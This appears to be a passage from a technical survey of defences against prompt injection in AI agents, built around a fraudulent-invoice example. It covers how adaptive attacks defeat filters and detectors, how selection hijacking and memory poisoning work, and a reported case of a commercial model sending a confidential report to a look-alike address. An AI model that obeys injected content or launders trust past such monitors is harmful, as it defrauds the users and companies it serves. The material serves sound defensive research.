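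This check works like the supplier register, but it uses an email address instead of an account number. The attackers in these tests used look-alike addresses, but a forged copy of the real address would match, so the check also depends on the mail server to detect forgeries.

SA-CUA completed 8% of the email tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and 36% with GPT-5.6-Luna, compared with 83% and 100% of the Reddit tasks with replaced values. The email tasks were long, and the agent struggled to promote what it needed while most of the mailbox was hidden. Relying on a better model is not a complete defence either. The researchers tried ten of their harder attacks on two commercial models with the provider's own safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, but Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a confidential sales report to a look-alike address.

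One website task asks the agent to send $100 to a shop using "the correct account number". The number appears only on an untrusted page, so no route can promote it. The unprotected agent completes the payment, but SA-CUA doesn't. SA-CUA could have checked the number if it had a register that listed the shop's account.

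## What sanitisation cannot guarantee

A sanitiser can establish that an email contains exactly one amount in the right format, but not, from the email alone, that the company owes that amount. It also can't establish that a paragraph of text contains no instructions. Some of these gaps have good partial remedies, while others are inherent in the task.

### Correct form and false values

A German bank account number in the international format (IBAN) has 22 characters: the letters DE, two check digits, and 18 digits for the bank and the account. The bank calculates the check digits from the other 18. Write those 18 digits followed by 131400, where 13 and 14 stand for D and E, and call the result N. The check digits are then

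c = 98 − (N mod 97).

A sanitiser can repeat this calculation, but the number of a fraudster's genuine account passes it too. No calculation on the digits can show whether the account belongs to the supplier.

Typed answers can also be false. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), a quarantined agent can pass only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to the agent that acts. An attacker can't write a new command in any of these types. The paper excludes misleading or bogus inputs from its threat model because they don't change the agent's task. But a false amount on an invoice can cost the company money even when the task stays the same.

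*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious version. The agent sees placeholders where a web page contains strangers' text, and asks a quarantined model typed questions about the hidden parts. If the agent has to choose one item from several, an attacker can write an item that makes the quarantined model identify it as the right one. The agent then carries out the user's plan on the wrong item. The researchers call this selection hijacking and suggest asking about all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering. With this check, the assistant would notice a conflict if a real and a fake invoice both claimed to come from Supplier A, but it would not detect the fake if that were the only one to arrive.

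The best response is to check the value against trusted data, as the selection and matching sanitisers do. This works when the company already has a record, but a new supplier has no entry in the register. Its first account number has to come from outside as untrusted data, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it, as happened with every entry already in the register.

### How much influence a small output carries

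If a sanitiser can promote any of N values, one promotion carries at most log₂ N bits of an attacker's influence. After k promotions the planner has received one of at most Nᵏ sequences, so the limit is

log₂(Nᵏ) = k · log₂ N.

| What the planner receives | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| One German IBAN (18 free digits) | 10¹⁸ | about 60 |
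| Three German IBANs | 10⁵⁴ | about 179 |

The check digits add nothing to the count, because the other digits determine them. Sixty yes-or-no answers carry as much information as one IBAN, so a designer who wants a firm limit on the total has to cap the number of questions as well as the size of each answer. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for a similar reason. A list of 100 integers between 0 and 127 carries 700 bits, enough to spell a 100-character sentence in ASCII, which a language model might decode.

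A rejection also carries information if the planner reacts to it. A question with the outcomes yes, no and rejected can carry up to log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits. *ChannelGuard* (2026) proves the same limit for a gate that screens messages between agents, but states that it does not prove the gate catches every attack.

That caution is right, because a bit count ignores how bad each outcome is. Let H(r) be the loss that follows if the sanitiser promotes the value r, and let R again be the set of values that the attacker can get promoted. An attacker will choose the most harmful one, so the company's exposure is

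max H(r), over all r in R.

Suppose the planner has prepared a payment of €50,000 and asks only whether the supplier's email confirms delivery. The answer carries one bit, but it determines whether the payment goes out, because the planner has already settled everything else. If the goods never left the warehouse, the harm from a yes, H(yes), is €50,000. By contrast, an 18-digit reference that the planner copies into the memo line of a correct payment carries about 60 bits and can do very little harm.

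A low bit count makes a plan easier to review. If a program depends on one yes-or-no answer, a developer can read both branches and decide whether each is acceptable, but nobody can do that for 10¹⁸ branches. A spending limit helps more directly because it lowers H for every value.

When a decision draws on many outsiders, the designer can limit how much each one influences it. The shopping agent that Jacob and colleagues built gives a quarantined model one product review at a time and receives two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The agent then takes the median of each score across all the reviews. Suppose nine honest reviews have support scores of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7. Their median is 4. One fake review scoring 10 raises it to 4.5, but ten such fakes raise it to 10. Nikolić and colleagues rely on the same kind of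 separation and accept that an attacker who controls a large enough fraction of the reviews can still skew the result. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to post fake reviews in bulk.

### Free text has no grammar to check against

A parser for amounts works because a programmer can write down what an amount looks like. Nobody can write down a rule that separates instructions from information, because the effect of a sentence depends on the reader and the task as well as the words. For example, "Payments after 1 June go to our new account" is a statement of fact, but a bookkeeper who believes it will act on it. "Please find our invoice attached" is harmless, although it is grammatically a command.

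Without such a rule, a company has no definition of valid text, so it can't certify a sanitiser as Clark and Wilson require. Developers therefore train a classifier on examples of attacks, or ask a language model to remove anything that looks like an instruction. Either method may work well on ordinary attacks, but an attacker can keep rewriting a text until it gets through.

### Adaptive attacks on filters

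Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how much this matters. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, took twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They then attacked each one with methods that adapt to its responses, including automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of the twelve mainly address users who misuse a model themselves. The results for eight of the defences against prompt injection were:

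| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers that separate trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors that flag suspicious text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector that flags suspicious text | 71% |
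| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The tests used different benchmarks, so the rates aren't comparable across defences. The tests also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, who in the detector tests could see each detector's confidence score. Many real attackers are weaker. But the team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Together, they succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

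Many of the texts that got past the detectors weren't obviously harmful or clearly meant to override the user. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have rejected legitimate text much more often. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

Follow-up studies in 2026 gave attackers less information and found the same pattern at lower rates. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) let an automated attacker see only whether each attempt worked and gave it six rounds to revise its attack on each target. The table shows the results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

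| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

DataFilter removes suspected instructions from the text, much as a free-text sanitiser would. DRIFT restricts the agent's tool calls but also uses a language model to look for conflicting instructions. GPT-4o-mini is an old and easily misled model, and a stronger model would lower these rates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar rise on another small model, Qwen3-4B, where the success rate of the best attack, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacks adapted.

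Newer models are still vulnerable to attacks that adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks and allowed up to 64 attempts on each. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 30.66% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% for each of the other five agents.

Results also depend heavily on the attacker's method and budget. In one comparison in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing automated attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while a new one broke 6 with at most 25 queries each. A low attack success rate can therefore result from a weak attack as well as from a strong defence.

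Defences that don't have to recognise an injection have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output check in application code let no secrets leak in 15,000 attacks. A program can search for a secret it already knows, but it has no list of every sentence that might mislead a planner.

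In a small adaptive test by Narisetty and colleagues, the only defence that remained effective was Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make. The standard attack succeeded against it 4.2% of the time, and their adaptive attack 2.6%. They call the contrast with filters suggestive, not conclusive.

### Why a model's summary stays untrusted

A company could try to avoid the filtering problem by having a quarantined model summarise each email, leaving out any instructions in it, and then promoting the summary. The contamination rule labels the summary U because the model read the email. To justify promoting it, the company would need some reason to think that the email's author no longer controls the summary's content.

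If an email manipulates the model that summarises it, the summary may contain whatever the attacker wants. Nikolić and colleagues assume this worst case for every model that reads an attacker's text. Even an accurate summary of a fraudulent email will report that the supplier's bank details have changed, and the planner will then receive that false claim with the label T.

A summary also leaves a great deal of room. A hundred English words take up about 130 tokens. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is

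130 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 2,000 bits.

Most of those combinations are nonsense, so the real figure is much lower but will still far exceed the 60 bits of an IBAN. A second model can't safely approve the summary either, because it would have to read the summary to do so.

The summary is still useful at U. The assistant can show it to an employee or send it to the accounts department under a policy that accepts untrusted text.

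### Tasks that consist of following untrusted content

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to implement the feature described in a public repository's issue. Anyone can write an issue, so its text is labelled U, but it is also the only description of the work.

No sanitiser can remove the influence of the issue's author and leave the task intact. Let u₁ and u₂ be two issues that ask for different features. The agent must act differently on them to do its job, so A(t, u₁) ≠ A(t, u₂). Under the promotion guarantee, the actions are the same whenever s(u₁) = s(u₂). The sanitiser must therefore produce different outputs for the two issues, and the author determines which output the agent receives by choosing what to write. For the agent to handle N different requests correctly, the sanitiser needs at least N outputs and must let through at least log₂ N bits.

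In the coding agent that Jacob and colleagues built, a quarantined agent reads the bug report and passes on only the type of bug, the likely size of the repair, and the files and line numbers involved. A separate planner, which never sees the report, examines the code and writes three repair plans, and a quarantined judge chooses one by number. This narrow channel can be enough for bugs because the faulty code exists independently of the report, so the planner can look for the fault itself.

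An agent can learn what a new feature should do only from someone's description of it, so the researchers used a language model to remove feature requests from their benchmark, which reduced it from 300 cases to 235. Even for bugs, a false report could lead the agent to "repair" working code, such as a password check.

Attacks succeed more often when the user leaves the choice of action to outside content. Ma and colleagues compared fully specified requests, requests missing a detail such as the amount, and open-ended requests such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list" at a given web address. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded on 87.5% of the open-ended requests, against 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded on 54.2% of the open-ended requests and 17.3% of the fully specified ones. An attacker can write the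 harmful action as one more item on the list, so the filter has nothing unusual to detect.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which all restrict actions, kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. For many open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data. This blocks a harmful item on the list, but it would also block a legitimate one that required the agent to change something.

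Purchases can have the same difficulty. Seip and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition. Often the seller's description is the only evidence that the laptop meets the condition, so the agent has no independent source to check it against.

A sensible compromise is to let the user delegate a limited task. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a request such as "follow this recipe" as authorising actions that come from the recipe, within the scope the user gave. For the coding agent, that scope might allow editing a separate copy of the code and running its tests without network access or passwords. Whoever wrote the issue can still influence every line the agent writes, so the finished code should carry the label U. Otherwise a harmful line could take effect later, when someone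 runs the program with more permissions.

### Biased judgement without an injected command

Suppose the user asks the assistant to compare three quotes for office chairs and recommend a supplier. Supplier C's quote includes the sentence "Leading procurement experts regard us as the most dependable supplier in Europe." The sentence contains no command or false account number. A quarantined model reads the quotes and answers "C" from the permitted list of A, B and C. The sanitiser promotes the answer, and the planner places the order. Every component has followed the label rules, but the model might have chosen A without Supplier C's sentence.

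Qu and colleagues call the missing property *judgment integrity*. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data that the agent must read, and J(q, d) its decision. Let δ be a change to the data that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it doesn't alter the answer a correct reasoner would give. The combination d ⊕ δ is the data with that change. Judgment integrity requires

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every task-irrelevant δ.

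Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. If an author adds a claim that leading experts consider the paper the best in its field, the review should not change, because the paper's technical contribution is the same.

They say CaMeL fully protects which tools an agent calls and where its data goes, but does not protect its judgement at all. CaMeL checks tool calls, and a review can be biased without any unauthorised call. Isolation can't help much either, because the agent has to use the untrusted text as evidence for its decision.

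Judgment integrity resembles the weakened form of noninterference that permits promotion. It would hold if a sanitiser could extract exactly the task-relevant part of the untrusted content d and the model saw nothing else. But deciding what is relevant is a large part of the judgment, so a model that does the extracting can be misled in the same way as a model that reads d directly.

Qu and colleagues anticipate the objection that the property is too vague. They reply that judgement is harder to formalise than a tool call, and that their definition at least identifies a gap in other definitions. This is a reasonable defence, but the definition leaves an important case unclear. Suppose Supplier C falsely promises delivery in two days. If the correct reasoner knows only what the quotes say, the lie is relevant and may change the decision. If the correct reasoner knows the real delivery time,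 the lie is irrelevant, and the agent must detect it from the supplier's text alone. The definition doesn't rule out being misled by lies under the first reading, and no agent could reliably satisfy the second.

*BrowseSafe++* offers some evidence that answers are harder to protect than actions. Adaptive attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the attacker only wanted a particular answer, and on 7.90% of those where the attacker wanted the agent to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. The attacks could include commands, so these rates don't isolate the bias caused by persuasive language. But a user who acts on a manipulated answer may do what the attacker wanted without the agent taking any action that the kernel could block.

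The company can reduce the problem by giving the model less to judge. A quarantined model could extract the price, delivery time and warranty from each quote in a separate call, and ordinary code could rank the suppliers by weights that the user has set. Praise from unnamed experts would be left out because there is no field for it. A supplier can still lie about the delivery time or manipulate the extraction. The method also works much better for choosing office chairs than for judging scientific papers, whose quality can't be reduced to a few fields.

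### Pressure towards permissive sanitisers

The kernel checks only whether a sanitiser has the privilege to promote, so it accepts one that returns its input unchanged, s(u) = u, just as it accepts a careful parser. Giving the kernel the sanitiser's code wouldn't solve this in general, because Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its outputs have a given non-trivial property. A developer can still prove that one short parser meets its specification, but somebody has to decide whether the specification is strict enough.

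That person will hear far more about rejected invoices than about bad promotions. Suppose a company receives 200 genuine invoices a week. A strict parser rejects ten of them because of unusual layouts, and a looser one rejects one. Employees must process those ten by hand and will complain. The looser parser would also accept a fraudulent invoice, but nobody notices this until one arrives, and until then the company's records make the looser parser look better.

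Published tests show how strong this pressure can be. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and Protect AI cut the number of ordinary tasks agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model tested. On GitLab, a code-sharing site, the typed questions that Nikolić and colleagues allowed weren't enough for some tasks, such as reporting what feature an issue requests. When they let the quarantined model return free text with the user's approval, the agent completed as many tasks as an undefended one.

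The same trade-off appears when software first decides which parts of a web page to trust. Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA's rules, which hide everything they don't recognise, with the automatic labels of Untrusted Content Masking, which hide only what they recognise as untrusted. The ranges cover two language models that wrote the rules.

| Result on 115 captured web pages | SA-CUA | Untrusted Content Masking |
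|---|---|---|
| Untrusted free text left visible | 0% | 37–44% |
| Trusted content hidden | 56–77% | About 5% |

In the masking system's own evaluation on three websites, the labels did worst on GitLab, where they missed about 10.5% of the groups of untrusted elements. Seip and colleagues used more sites, other models and a broader definition of untrusted content, so the two results don't directly conflict. But someone who tried both systems when there was no attack would probably prefer the one that hides 5% of the trusted content.

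A company can limit the damage from a permissive sanitiser by giving each sanitiser its own integrity tag. The payment policy could then accept amounts that carry the amount parser's tag and refuse anything with only the summariser's tag. The company can also regularly send fraudulent invoices to each sanitiser and report how many it promotes and how many genuine ones it rejects. The testers need to revise the fraudulent invoices after each failed attempt, because PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini before Ma and colleagues began adapting their attacks.

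## Other ways back to trust

The company could pay this morning's invoice without using a sanitiser. An employee could approve the payment, or two independent company systems could confirm the amount. The company could also avoid promotion by restarting the assistant without the email, or by letting it use only values that a trusted source has already supplied.

### Human approval

A person can approve data, in which case the kernel relabels it T and later actions can use it freely. They can also approve a single action, and the kernel then lets that one call through without changing any labels.

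*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an email that lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the user approves the email, the planner can read it, stay at T and do all ten jobs with that one approval. If the planner reads the email without approval, it drops to U and the user has to approve each of the ten calls.

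The single question saves time, but the user then vouches for the whole email. If an attacker has added an eleventh job, the planner will do that too. Ten separate approvals are more tedious, but the user would be asked specifically about an unexpected payment.

PerMIT, a memory system for agents (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), asks the user to approve smaller pieces of data. A quarantined model searches the untrusted memory, and the planner receives only references to the results. Before the planner can read a value or pass it to a sensitive tool, a *confirm* step shows the user the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The approval covers only those bytes for that one tool, so changing even one digit requires a new approval.

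Jiang and colleagues prove that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either a value the user typed or one the user confirmed for that tool. A second theorem concerns the planner's choices. Take two runs with the same user input, the same starting state and the same random choices, but different untrusted memory. Let D₁ and D₂ be everything the users saw and decided in the two runs, and let B₁ and B₂ be what the planners did. Then

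B₁ = B₂ whenever D₁ = D₂.

This has the same form as the guarantee for a sanitiser, except that a person's screen and answers replace the sanitiser's output. The attacker can therefore promote any value the person will accept.

An approval in PerMIT doesn't expire, and it isn't tied to a task or to a position in the tool call. An employee who confirms €400 for the payment tool in March has also authorised the agent to use €400 in April, and the proof doesn't rule out using a confirmed invoice reference as an account number. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses a narrower approval, which is safer for payments. It works once and covers the tool, the value, the amount and the time, and any change after approval makes it void.

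Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants an instruction in an agent's memory and triggers it in a later session. No attack succeeded when a simulated user always decided correctly. But even when the confirm step accepted everything, attacks succeeded only 10% of the time on two models and never on the other two. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from hiding the memory, so the test can't show how well confirmation works. Language models playing the user also stopped every attack, but nobody has tested them against an attacker who adapts to their answers.

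### How many approvals a task needs

Kolluri and colleagues measure an agent's autonomy by how rarely it needs a person. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls that the label policy doesn't allow by itself. The total number of approvals is

load = Σ v(τ), over the runs that complete their task.

Their second measure is the share of all n tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each:

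C(k) = (number of completed tasks with v(τ) ≤ k) / n.

C(0) is the share of tasks that the agent completes alone. Earlier tests often compared a protected agent's C(0) with the results of an undefended agent, for which nobody counted approvals. Many products ask a person to approve every consequential action, so this comparison overstates how much labels reduce an agent's autonomy.

Their planner, PRUDENTIA, adds three things to FIDES. The model receives its own current label and the policy for each tool, so it can avoid plans that the kernel would refuse. Before it opens a hidden value, it must explain why it needs the value and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to approve the value when opening it, as with the list of ten jobs, and so stay at T. If none of the later calls is consequential, it can skip the approval and drop to U. The table shows the results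 on AgentDojo with o3-mini.

| Agent | Completed without approval, C(0) | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

Labels removed most of the approvals, and the new planner removed only a few more. The planner made a bigger difference with o4-mini, where total approvals fell from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2, although the agent completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, but those tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read the hidden text.

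The counts assume that the person always answers correctly, but people who face frequent security prompts can get used to them and approve without thinking. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier studies for this effect but didn't measure it, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test PerMIT on people. The case for asking less often is still plausible. Suppose an employee sees 17 requests a week and one in a thousand is fraudulent. Fraudulent requests then arrive more than a year apart on average, so the employee has good reason to expect the next request to be honest.

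### A fresh process

The company can also discard a contaminated planner and start a new one. If a launcher starts the new process with the inputs x₁ to xₙ, the new label is

L(new) = L(launcher) ⊔ L(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ).

The new planner is at T only if the launcher and every input are at T. Nothing gets promoted, because the email and everything the old planner wrote after reading it stay at U. The launcher guarantees only that it has not passed any of that material to the new planner.

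Leaving out the old session's notes isn't always enough. The user's request is safe only if the launcher takes the original wording, since the old planner might have rephrased it. People can also carry data across. If an employee copies an account number from the old session's answer into a new request, the kernel labels it T because the employee typed it.

Whether a new process can be trusted depends on who starts it. In ActPlane, the Linux system that tracks labels through system calls, a child process inherits its parent's labels on fork, but Zheng and colleagues also say that a new subprocess can start without them. If an agent could drop its own labels by starting such a subprocess, inheritance would protect nothing. Fork gives the child a copy of the parent's memory, including any email in it. Running a new program replaces that memory, but the parent still chooses the program and its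 arguments, and it can pass on open files and settings.

The two rules are compatible only if a trusted process outside the agent's control starts the clean subprocess and chooses everything it receives. If a contaminated agent asks for a clean subprocess, the subprocess it gets should inherit the agent's labels.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system for recovering from contamination, gives every child the parent's current label, because the parent could otherwise use a clean child to launder secrets it had already read. The same argument applies to trust, since the parent could pass an attacker's instructions to the child and let the child act on them.

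A restart recovers only work that doesn't need the email, such as paying the fixed monthly fee. The new planner also needs a trusted record of past payments, and it has to pay before it opens the email again.

### Derivation from trusted data

A monitor that can't look inside an agent can still compare what the agent sends out with what trusted sources have given it. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, run the agent in a virtual machine, whose only exits for files and network traffic pass through a monitor on the host computer. The monitor keeps a set Kᵢ of all the values that the agent has received from trusted sources up to event i, starting with the values in the user's request. A value x in an outgoing action counts as trusted if

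norm(x) = norm(k) for some k in Kᵢ,

where norm changes the text to lower case and removes spaces.

Suppose the agent has read the supplier register, which lists account numbers in groups of four. If the agent requests a payment to one of these numbers without the spaces, the number still matches and counts as trusted. A fraudster's number from the email doesn't match anything in the set. The agent can't add values to the set by writing them itself, so repeating the fraudster's number in its own notes doesn't make it trusted.

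Only the values that steer an action need to match, such as the recipient of a message or the command to run. The body of a message can contain untrusted text. For each action, the monitor then chooses one of three responses:

- It **refuses** an action that an explicit rule forbids.
- It **releases** an action whose steering values all match, provided the recipient may receive any secrets in it.
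- It **defers** everything else.

Deferral lets the agent keep working while the monitor waits for more evidence. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a coding agent reads a setup guide with instructions to install a script that runs at every commit. Many honest guides include such a step. Kairos writes the script to a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its work, the script runs and tries to send out a private key, which the policy blocks. A decision-maker (a person or a language model) then reviews what happened and discards the script.

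Kairos treats such actions like a database transaction. It *commits* them by applying the file changes and sending the held requests, or *aborts* them so that nobody outside sees them. A held network request gets a stand-in reply, so the agent can carry on as if the request had succeeded. If the agent needs the real reply, for example to fetch a page, the decision-maker has to decide whether to allow the request before it goes out. An abort doesn't roll back the agent's memory, so Kairos tells the agent that the action never took place.

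The table compares an undefended agent with one under Kairos, where a language model made the decisions.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4.1) | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
| AgentDyn, with open-ended tasks (GPT-4o) | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, with adaptive attacks (GPT-4o-mini) | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% | Not reported |

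The matching rule provided most of the security. When Kairos refused everything it would otherwise have deferred to the language model, attacks succeeded about as often as before, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks. Trusted data alone was therefore enough for about half of the work Kairos could do, and the rest depended on a model that reads untrusted text and that an attacker can try to manipulate. The adaptive attacks that still succeeded were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, which the model treated as permission.

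These results come from simulated tools and one run of each configuration. The virtual machine's file and network checks added only a millisecond or two per operation in a separate speed test, but the attack tests didn't include them.

Matching has another weakness that better judgement by the language model wouldn't fix. Suppose the agent has read the whole register, and an email leads it to pay Supplier B instead of Supplier A. Supplier B's account number is in the register, so it matches and Kairos can release the payment. The rule checks where a value came from, but not why the agent chose it. Short values can also match by accident, since a false amount of 400 may equal an unrelated 400 from a trusted source.

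A value that the agent has legitimately changed causes the opposite problem. If the register lists two fees and the agent adds them up, the total matches nothing and Kairos defers the payment. This mistake is safe for trust but not for secrets, because an agent that disguises a password can get it past the check. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values.

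### Independent corroboration

Louck's memory system, TMA-NM, allows an untrusted value to drive an action when several trusted parties confirm it. Each party, or *principal*, is a person, organisation or system with its own verified identity. For an action that depends on a value v, the system works through four steps:

1. If v didn't come from untrusted memory, allow the action.
2. If at least k independent trusted principals vouch for v, allow it. The default is k = 2.
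3. If the user has approved this exact action, use up that approval and allow it.
4. Otherwise, refuse it.

The system counts the principals vouching for data by the channel through which their data arrived. If ten emails agree on an amount, none of them counts as vouching for it, because none of the senders is a trusted principal. An email that contains the claim "bank-confirmed" doesn't count either.

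Requiring two principals helps only if they can fail separately. Suppose each one wrongly vouches for a false amount with probability p. If their errors are independent, both do so with probability p². Now suppose they also share a data source that is wrong with probability r, and that both repeat its error. The probability becomes

r + (1 − r)p².

With p and r both at 1%, the risk rises from 0.01% to about 1.01%, so the second principal adds almost no protection.

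Louck tested this by having an attacker take control of some of the principals:

| Principals that the attacker controls | Required vouchers | Attacks that succeed if the system only counts vouchers | Attacks that succeed if it also checks for shared domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two, independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two, in the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two, independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

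The check counts principals in one administrative domain as a single source of confirmation, and it works only if someone has recorded the connection between them. Suppose the purchasing and accounting systems belong to different vendors, but both import amounts from the software that scans incoming invoices. An attacker's email could then put €4,000 into both systems, which would appear to confirm the amount independently. If the labels followed the data through the scanner, both copies would be U and neither would count as confirmation.

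The first step also leaves a gap when an attacker controls one trusted system and supplies a false account number directly through it. The number didn't come from untrusted memory, so the action needs no vouchers. To close the gap, the company would have to require two vouchers for every large payment, whatever the label of its data.

No attack succeeded against TMA-NM in 4,032 runs on eight models, whereas 31.2% succeeded against an undefended agent. The benchmark gave every item its correct origin, so this mainly shows that the rule works when the labels are right. When Louck removed the routes for raising trust, the share of useful tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%, which is a more informative result. It is unknown how often a real company has two independent sources for an invoice.

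PerMIT applies the same idea to people and agents who share a memory. Once N users have confirmed an entry for a tool, later users can rely on it without checking. If the attacker controls f of those users, a harmful entry still has to get past N − f honest reviewers. When each of them catches it with probability at least q, whatever the others decided, the chance that all of them miss it is at most

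(1 − q)^(N − f).

With N = 10, f = 2 and q = 60%, this is about 0.07%. The real limit is higher, because disputed entries can also win approval from a panel, and requiring more confirmations doesn't reduce that risk. Reviewers who run the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so q falls sharply once one of them misses a text. Jiang and colleagues ran live trials with up to 90 agents from one model family, and none of 12 planted entries gained the community's approval, but 12 attempts are too few to rule out a success rate of one in five.

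### Recovery in APPA

Each of the systems above offers ways around a refusal, and APPA also works out which of the available ones would help. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that an agent blocked by its own label can't fix the problem by reading more, since a join never moves a label back towards T. Many agents nevertheless respond to a refusal by trying again.

When APPA refuses a call, it searches the recovery steps that the company has registered and tells the agent which of them would allow the call. If the planner has already read the email and dropped to U, two kinds of step can help with the payment:

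- An authority, such as a finance manager or a fixed rule, can permit this exact call. The planner stays at U, and the next payment needs a new ruling.
- A registered sanitiser can produce a replacement for the untrusted data.

A separate step can assign a label to data from a tool that nobody has labelled yet, but the label can't exceed a limit set in advance.

APPA can also keep the planner from dropping to U. Before opening the email, the planner can create a child that reads it and returns only a typed value, as a quarantined model does. The child can still return a false amount of the right type, so the company has to decide whether to accept that value as T. If the planner has already read the email, the child inherits U and this step no longer helps.

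To choose a route in time, APPA needs to predict the effect of a call. If the planner's label is L and a tool is expected to return data labelled d, APPA checks the call against

L ⊔ d.

Suppose a tool fetches an invoice from the mailbox and pays it in one call. A kernel that checked only L would allow the payment, because the planner is still at T when the call is made. APPA checks the combined label and refuses the call. It also checks a tool's actual output before the planner can read it, in case the prediction was wrong.

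Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 corporate workflows with three models. It completed 87–91% of the runs, and none of the attacks succeeded. With one model, removing the suggested recovery steps cut completion from 88% to 35.0%, and removing the children cut it to 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case. This is good evidence that agents fail many tasks because of refusals they could have resolved. However, the workflows were designed to test authorisation and recovery, so they favour a system built for those purposes. On a second benchmark, APPA again stopped every attack but completed only 64–77% of the runs.

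### The routes compared on the invoice

Suppose the invoice asks for €400, the supplier's account number is in the register, and the planner needs the amount. A fraudster might instead send an invoice for €4,000.

| Route | What it promotes | Who vouches | Can the assistant pay the €400? | How the fraud could succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitiser that matches the purchase order | The amount | The purchase order | Yes, if the order says €400 | Someone has entered a false order |
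| Approval of exact data | The amount, for one tool | An employee | Yes | The employee confirms €4,000 without checking |
| Approval of one action | Nothing | An employee | Yes, once | The employee approves the payment without checking |
| Fresh process | Nothing | The launcher | No, because the amount is in the email | Someone carries the false amount into the new session |
| Derivation, as in Kairos | A matching copy of a trusted value | The source of that value | Yes, if a trusted source also gave €400 | €4,000 matches an unrelated trusted value, or the decision-maker releases it |
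| Corroboration, as in TMA-NM | The amount | Two independent principals | Yes, if both confirm €400 | Both rely on the same false source |
| Recovery, as in APPA | Nothing, or a sanitiser's output | An authority or a sanitiser | Yes, if either accepts it | The authority or the sanitiser makes a mistake |

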